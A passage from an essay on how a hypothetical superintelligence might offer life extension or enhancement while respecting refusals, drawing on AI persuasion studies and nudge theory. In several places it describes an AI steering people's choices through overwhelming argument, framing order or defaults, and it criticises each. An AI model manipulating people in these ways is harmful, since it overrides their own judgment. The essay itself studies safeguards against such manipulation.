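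However, the chatbot didn't make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Parents who had the chatbot learned more about HPV and were much more likely to consult a health professional, so it probably helped willing parents to act. Tsai distinguishes between distrusting someone's judgment and distrusting their will, their ability to carry out what they decide. The chatbot seems to have made up for weak will, which would help a woman who wants life extension but keeps putting off going to the clinic. The study offers little evidence that a chatbot could change the mind of a woman who doesn't want life extension.

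*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) also tested parents' intentions to have their children vaccinated against HPV. Official health materials raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, while conversations of about three minutes with two versions of a chatbot raised them by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, the materials still had a modest effect, but the chatbots no longer did.

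In both trials, parents were deciding for their children. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) studied people's decisions about their own bodies, but it measured what they intended to do. That matters because in the Chinese trial, vaccinations rose while willingness didn't. None of these experiments asked a healthy person to make an irreversible choice about how long to live.

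### If it could get a yes from anyone

If the superintelligence could persuade anyone to agree to anything, the woman's agreement might be very little evidence of whether the treatment suited her.

For example, suppose there is an even chance that life extension suits her values. When an ordinary doctor explains it, 80% of the people it suits say yes, and so do 20% of the people it doesn't suit. If she says yes to this doctor, the chance that it suits her rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that a superintelligence gets a yes from 99.9% of the people it suits and 99.5% of the people it doesn't. If she says yes to the superintelligence, the chance rises only to 50.1%.

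Consent also gives permission, but hers may not be valid, depending on what led up to it. In *Re T*, English judges set aside a patient's refusal of blood partly because her mother's influence had overridden her will. Influence of that kind can invalidate consent too.

Agreement with such a persuader may still count. A geometry teacher might be able to convince every student of Pythagoras's theorem, and also be charming enough to convince them of nonsense. If she uses the proof, the students still have good grounds for believing the theorem, because the proof wouldn't work for a false one. So we should ask whether the method the superintelligence actually uses would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion.

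Current AI gets a mixed result on this test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, is a little more encouraging. An AI that could use facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in a conspiracy by about 12 points on average, even without instructions to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did far worse. People seem to respond to evidence, or at least to what looks like evidence.

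A practical version of the test would have a second superintelligence argue for refusing as skillfully as the first argues for accepting. If the woman agrees with whichever one spoke last, neither answer shows much about her. If she keeps returning to the same answer, it probably reflects her own view.

She might also accept without following the arguments, because the superintelligence has been right about everything else. Many patients agree to surgery on this basis, and few people think their consent is worthless. Galley says that a persuader aims for more than this, expecting the other person to see *why* the reasons support the conclusion. Trusting an expert can still be a good way to decide, provided she has chosen to rely on the expert and knows she is doing so.

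### What would protect her?

She could agree in advance to let the superintelligence try to change her mind. Marshall thinks that fully informed, rational consent to being persuaded can remove the disrespect, even when the persuader uses underhanded tricks. But the superintelligence would have to get that consent with a plain question, because if it used its full powers of persuasion to get her to agree, her agreement wouldn't show that she had really consented.

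Other protections don't depend on her wanting the conversation.

| Protection | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on attempts | Being worn down | One conversation may be enough |
| A right not to be asked again | Unwanted visits | She may miss news that would change her mind |
| Disclosure of the aim | Hidden purposes | The arguments may persuade her anyway |
| Arguments for both sides | Selective evidence | She has two overwhelming persuaders instead of one |
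| An independent adviser | Having to face the superintelligence alone | It may persuade the adviser too |
| A waiting period | Agreement that soon fades | She may not have time to wait |

Researchers have tested disclosure more than the others, with conflicting results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a simple label made little difference, but a card stating the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues. A short warning also helped in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably make it less persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that standard transparency measures did very little to stop chatbots from steering shoppers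 toward sponsored products.

Disclosure can be worthwhile even when it doesn't weaken the arguments, because good arguments shouldn't depend on hiding the speaker's aim. Once the woman knows what the superintelligence wants, she can decide whether to talk to it at all. She can also ask what it has left out.

Limiting the length and frequency of a superintelligence's messages might help more than a warning. Hackenburg's AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write about 50 words at a time, with a minute and a half between messages. A superintelligence might well persuade her in 50 words, but she would have time to think about them.

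The woman's adviser can help without being able to beat the superintelligence in a debate. None of the human persuaders in Hackenburg's first two experiments did better than the AI, but an old friend could still notice that she sounds unlike herself, or tell her to sleep on it. The friend would be more useful if the superintelligence hadn't already spent a month talking to them about the same thing.

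The evidence most clearly supports the waiting period, since most of the AI's effect disappeared within ten months. If she says yes, the superintelligence could stay off the subject for six months and then ask her once more. If she still wants the treatment then, her agreement is much more likely to last. With a 2% yearly risk of death, she would have about a 1% chance of dying during the wait, which would reduce the extra years she could expect from the treatment by roughly 1%.

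For a woman who has already refused, a right not to be asked again is the strongest protection, because it works however persuasive the superintelligence is. She can still raise the subject herself. If an exception is allowed for important news, such as a treatment that also restores lost health, she should decide what counts as important, because a superintelligence that improves its treatments every week could otherwise use the exception to ask her every week.

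### The danger of keeping quiet

All these limits could leave people's mistakes uncorrected. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who talks to a waitress called Rebecca. She is five months pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has faked the science. David has the evidence with him but says nothing because he decides she can't weigh it properly.

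Galley thinks David's silence is paternalistic. He hasn't asked whether Rebecca wants to hear the evidence, and he has substituted his judgment of what she can handle for her own. Galley argues that we have a duty, though not an absolute one, not to give up on persuading people about moral questions because we distrust their ability to reason. David should assume that Rebecca has made a particular error, such as relying on a bad source, and talk to her about it.

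A superintelligence that never argued with the woman because it thought her a lost cause would be treating her as David treats Rebecca. It wouldn't be insulting her in that way if it stopped because she asked it to. Galley's view is harder to apply if the superintelligence kept quiet because its arguments would overwhelm anyone. It would then distrust her ability to resist, but no more than anyone else's. It could avoid the problem by arguing in a form she can handle, with short messages, visible sources and plenty of time to answer.

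The woman with the infection has much less time to decide, because without the cure she will die within days. A six-month wait would be useless to her, and a rule that allowed one conversation a year would let her die because of a misunderstanding. In her case, the superintelligence should be willing to argue more than once and to interrupt her.

Suppose she says she doesn't want to hear another word about the cure, and the superintelligence knows she is refusing because she thinks the treatment hurts. On Harter's view, it would wrong her by telling her that the treatment doesn't hurt. But telling her would take three seconds, and most people would forgive a friend who blurted it out. They would be less forgiving if she replied that pain had never really been her reason, and the friend came back an hour later with a new argument.

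## Do nudges and defaults respect a refusal?

A superintelligence that had stopped arguing with the woman could still influence her by how it presented the choice. It could mention the survival figures first, or treat every 70-year-old who doesn't object. She would have the same options as before.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it steers people toward what is good for them, and libertarian because they can still choose something else. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) distinguishes libertarian paternalists from coercive paternalists, who want mandates and bans, and from antipaternalists.

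*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination, and the device finds the route. To stop nudgers from choosing people's goals for them, Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

### Whose judgment counts?

The standard is easy to apply when people already know what they want. In one of Sunstein's examples, a professor has long meant to join her university's retirement plan but has never got around to it. She is very glad when the university starts enrolling its staff automatically. The standard also works for a smoker who wishes he could quit and finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packet.

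A 70-year-old who keeps meaning to go to the clinic is like Edna, and an automatic appointment would help her do what she already wants. The woman who thinks 85 years are enough doesn't want to go, so a nudge that got her to accept would make her worse off by the judgment she held beforehand.

She might say something different afterward. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses how much he could lose without it, so Thomas has it and is content. If the doctor had stressed how much he could lose by having it, Thomas would have gone without and been equally content. Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't show which outcome is better. He thinks we have to ask directly which would be better for Thomas, or see what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

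The economist Robert Sugden finds this unsatisfactory because any nudge that changed Thomas's decision would then count as making him better off (quoted in Collins, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*). In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he also accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two interpretations of their standard. Sunstein replies that they meant the standard only to limit what paternalists may do, not to clear themselves of paternalism.

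Asking people only afterward whether they are content limits a superintelligence very little, since it might be able to make them content with almost anything. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way.

### A nudge that changes the judge

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) tries to repair the standard for people whose values will change. His main example is someone who would rather not have children but, after adopting a child, would much prefer being a parent. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad, but only because the nudge changed what he wants.

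Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, and give each of them some weight. A nudge is legitimate if it comes out ahead on this weighted total both before and after it happens. His numbers for the parent also fit a woman who is considering the enhancement:

| | How she values an ordinary mind | How she values an enhanced mind |
|---|---|---|
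| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if she accepts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if she refuses | 12 | 8 |

Suppose she gives her present self three times as much weight as her future self. The enhanced life then scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, and the ordinary life scores 12. The enhanced life will also score higher afterward, as long as she gives her new self more weight than her old one. Pettigrew would therefore allow the nudge, although she doesn't want the enhancement now.

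Her approval both before and after isn't enough to make a nudge legitimate. Pettigrew explains why with the case of another parent, which we can also adapt. Suppose she now values the enhanced life at 128 and the ordinary one at 120. The procedure would raise her standards so much that she would value the enhanced life at only 12 and the ordinary one at 8. She would prefer the enhanced life both before and after, but the procedure would leave her thinking poorly of her whole life. With the same weights, the enhanced life scores 99 and the ordinary life 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

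This is a clear improvement on asking people only afterward, but a powerful nudger could still exploit it. Let *V* be how much the enhanced woman would value her new life and *w* the weight her present self gives to that later self. With the numbers in the table, the enhanced life scores higher beforehand when:

*w* > 4 / (*V* − 8)

If *V* is 128, she has to give her later self a weight of just over 3%. If the procedure made her love her new life so much that *V* was 4,008, just over 0.1% would be enough. Nudging people into a treatment therefore becomes easier to justify the more intensely it makes them love the result. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception doesn't cover a love of topology.

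Life extension raises a different problem because Pettigrew assumes that the weights always add up to one. He says in a footnote that this may be implausible when one possible life contains more selves than another. Suppose the woman has one self per year. Each self in the 500-year life would value that life at 90, and each self in the 15-year life would value that one at 100. The short life scores higher if we average these values (100 to 90), but the long life scores higher if we add them up (45,000 to 1,500). Whether the superintelligence may nudge her would depend on which method we use, and we can't work out from the example which is right.

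Many people have also never decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for a government to take advantage of this by nudging them toward ends they wouldn't have chosen, and compares it to party propaganda in schools. He worries about any actor with great power over people's lives, a description that fits a superintelligence even better than a government. But he allows the nudge if there is strong evidence that the person would have weighed her future selves in a way that favored it. A superintelligence might well have that evidence, but it could usually give her time to think the question through herself.

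### Is there a neutral way to ask?

Critics also complain that nudges often serve the nudger's own aims. An employer might, for instance, enroll its workers in a retirement plan with high fees. The superintelligence has nothing to sell, but it may have an aim that the woman doesn't share. If it designs its offer to make people live as long as possible, it is promoting its own idea of a good life.

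Defenders of nudging reply that options always have to be presented in some way. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is Carolyn, who runs a city's school cafeterias and knows that children eat more of whatever comes first. She has to put something first, so she might as well put the fruit there.

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, argues that even giving information usually involves nudging. The lawyer William Simon represented a Mrs. Jones, who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal over a minor traffic accident. He wanted the decision to be hers, so he told her the advantages and then the disadvantages, ending with the remark that a deal "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but she took the deal after a more experienced colleague went over the same considerations in a different order, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and left out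 the remark about justice.

Mrs. Jones's case shows how hard it is to inform people without influencing them, but it doesn't show that every way of influencing them is acceptable. Even when some influence is unavoidable, the person giving the information can still avoid objectionable kinds.

A superintelligence also has less excuse than Carolyn or Simon, because it can predict how each presentation will affect a particular person. If it knows that an undecided 70-year-old will accept when she hears the survival figures first, but refuse when she first talks about growing old with her friends, it decides her answer by choosing the order.

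The superintelligence could try to present the options neutrally. Patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). So the superintelligence could tell the woman both figures, a 97% chance of reaching 85 and a 3% chance of dying first. It could also list the options in one order on Monday and in reverse on Thursday. If her answers differed, it should tell her, because she would want to know that her decision had changed with the order.

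The superintelligence could instead require an active choice, waiting for an explicit yes or no before it treats anyone or records a refusal. This isn't perfectly neutral, since a person keeps aging while she decides. But she would have aged without the superintelligence too, and she can still accept later.

Finally, the superintelligence could let people decide how they want to be asked. At 60, the woman might request a single letter on her 70th birthday, or a conversation with her husband present. It would have to ask her that question too, and the wording could influence her. But much less depends on her answer, and she can change it whenever she likes.

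Some influence would remain even after the superintelligence had taken steps like these, and the defense that nudging is unavoidable covers only that influence. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy.

### How strong are nudges?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). An effect of that size would put a typical nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who were not nudged.

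But journals are more likely to publish studies in which the nudge worked. After correcting for this, Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that nudges work. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that both averages are meaningless because they combine such different interventions.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided some of the publication problem by looking at 126 trials covering 23 million people. These included every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudger wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute most of the gap to selective publication, which is a bigger problem when trials are small.

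So rewording a letter about life extension would probably change only a small share of people's answers. But if a superintelligence made the offer to everyone alive, 1.4% of them would be more than 100 million people.

Defaults can be much stronger, and even some critics of the nudging literature make an exception for them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites an American study in which automatic enrollment raised the share of new employees in a retirement plan from 49% to 86%. If automatic enrollment deterred nobody who would otherwise have joined, then out of every 100 new employees, 49 would have joined with or without it, 14 would have stayed out either way, and 37 would have followed the default.

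Nobody knows whether life extension would follow the same pattern, because people might give far more attention to a letter about living for 500 years than to one about a pension. If the pattern did hold, then for more than a third of people, the default would determine whether they aged.

### Choice engines

Sunstein hopes that AI can fit nudges to the individual. His *Brave New World?* (2024) describes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. One reason to want them is that the same nudge can help some people and hurt others. For example, households seem to benefit on average from reports on their energy use, but some would pay not to get them.

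Early trials of AI nudges have involved much smaller decisions than how long to live. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students in Beijing to receive a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use as text, as an image, or as an image with personal suggestions written by an AI. Over five weeks, the students who got suggestions had an electricity saving rate 18.3 percentage points higher than those who got text reports. The effect on hot water was smaller and could have been chance, and the image alone made no clear difference.

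The successful messages contained more planning and more advice about particular appliances. This would help a woman who wants life extension and can't organize herself to get it, but a woman who has decided against it doesn't need a plan. Framing and social norms may influence her more, and *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that both still work when an AI writes them into personalized recommendations.

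A choice engine could also recommend refusing. It might advise a man with 40 unfinished projects to accept life extension, but tell the 70-year-old that she seems happy as she is. Sunstein grades these engines by how strongly they steer people's choices. Some just provide a menu. A moderately paternalistic one adds "are you sure you want to?" questions or extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one forbids the options it discourages or makes them nearly impossible to choose. Five extra clicks might stop a tired woman of 84 with poor eyesight, even if they wouldn't stop a determined 70-year-old.

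In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect people's freedom, partly because they can account for individual differences. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord replies that being able to opt out isn't enough, because the engine decides which of a person's wishes are real preferences and which are biases. McCord also shares Krook's worry that people who stop making decisions lose the skill, and cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it.

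McCord's point about biases applies to the woman. An engine that treated her wish to grow old as status quo bias would steer her toward accepting, and would sincerely believe it was helping her get what she wanted. It should at least tell her what it has classified as a bias so that she can dispute it. His worry about lost judgment matters a great deal for a person who has consulted the engine since childhood and now has to decide whether to live for centuries, but less for someone who has made her own decisions for 70 years.

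### What should silence mean?

Silence can count as agreement. If a host says she will order pizza unless anyone objects, and everybody hears her, the guests who say nothing have agreed to pizza. They knew what their silence would mean and could easily have spoken up. If a 70-year-old doesn't answer a message about life extension, her silence may meet neither condition. She might be in the hospital that week, or mistake the message for a scam.

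This uncertainty is tolerable in a retirement plan because an employee enrolled by mistake keeps her money and can usually leave without losing much. Sunstein warns that automatic enrollment can still harm people who stay, through inertia, in a plan that doesn't suit them. Altering someone's body is different because doctors normally need a patient's permission to treat her, and she doesn't give it by leaving a letter unopened. Some countries presume consent to organ donation, but that applies to people who have died.

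| What happens by default | If it includes someone who didn't want it | If she would have wanted it but has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Savings plan | She can leave, perhaps with a small loss | She saves less until she joins |
| The cure | She survives an infection she had chosen to die of | She may die within days |
| Life extension in regular doses | She can skip the next dose | Each day's delay costs about nine days of expected life |
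| Permanent life extension | She can never age normally again | The same |
| The enhancement | A different mind decides whether to reverse it | She waits for a better memory |

As with Shiffrin's unconscious patients, there is a good case for acting without an answer only when the benefit is the cure. That case doesn't apply to the woman with the infection, because she has given an answer.

For life extension, the superintelligence could automatically book every 70-year-old a visit to the clinic, but treat only those who turned up and said yes. That would help people like Edna without extending anyone's life by 500 years just because they hadn't read a message.

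Enhancement by default would be the hardest to defend. People with poor memories would be the most likely to forget to opt out, and the superintelligence would then alter their minds because they forgot.

To respect a refusal, an opt-out system also has to treat it as lasting until the person withdraws it. Suppose the superintelligence enrolls everyone again each January, and the woman has a 1% chance of missing each opt-out form. Over 15 years, she has a 14% chance of getting a treatment she has consistently refused. If the form came every month, her chance would be 84%.

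She might hand the forms to an AI assistant, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* reports recent experiments suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to choice designs aimed at humans. She would need to give the assistant a firm instruction to refuse, rather than let it weigh the offer each time.

### When nearly everyone has accepted

Other people's choices would influence the woman even if the superintelligence asked its question perfectly. Sunstein points out in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that customs and traditions nudge people too. If 98 of her 100 old classmates stop aging, she could feel out of place at the next reunion even if nobody comments on it.

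The number is also information. In another of Sunstein's examples, a student called Joan who wants to drink less finally does so after learning that four out of five students at her university drink no more than twice a month. If most people of the woman's age and temperament have accepted, she has a reason to reconsider whether the long life might suit her.

But it is a weaker reason if they accepted by default. A company could truthfully tell its new employees that 86% of their colleagues had joined the retirement plan, even though only 49% had joined when they had to sign up themselves. A default could likewise create a large majority for life extension, which could then persuade people whom the default had missed. The superintelligence should therefore say how many people actively chose the treatment and how many didn't object.

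People may also overestimate how many others want the treatment, as most respondents did in Pew's 2013 survey. Publishing accurate figures could help people who refuse feel less alone, at least in the early years.

I don't think her classmates have to do anything about the pressure they create. They have as much right to accept as she has to refuse, and they don't owe her their company in old age. The superintelligence has more responsibility because it runs the program. It shouldn't, for example, publish lists of people who haven't accepted or give badges to those who have. Keeping refusals confidential would protect a woman who turned down the enhancement. It would do little for one who refused life extension, because anyone could see what she had chosen by the time she was 85.

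A superintelligence should keep life livable for people who refuse its benefits. A town where almost nobody ages might stop installing handrails, and its doctors might forget how to treat arthritis. A woman could still choose to grow old there, but that choice would make her life harder, though a superintelligence with unlimited supplies could easily keep the handrails. It needn't campaign for refusal, which would just be a nudge in the other direction.
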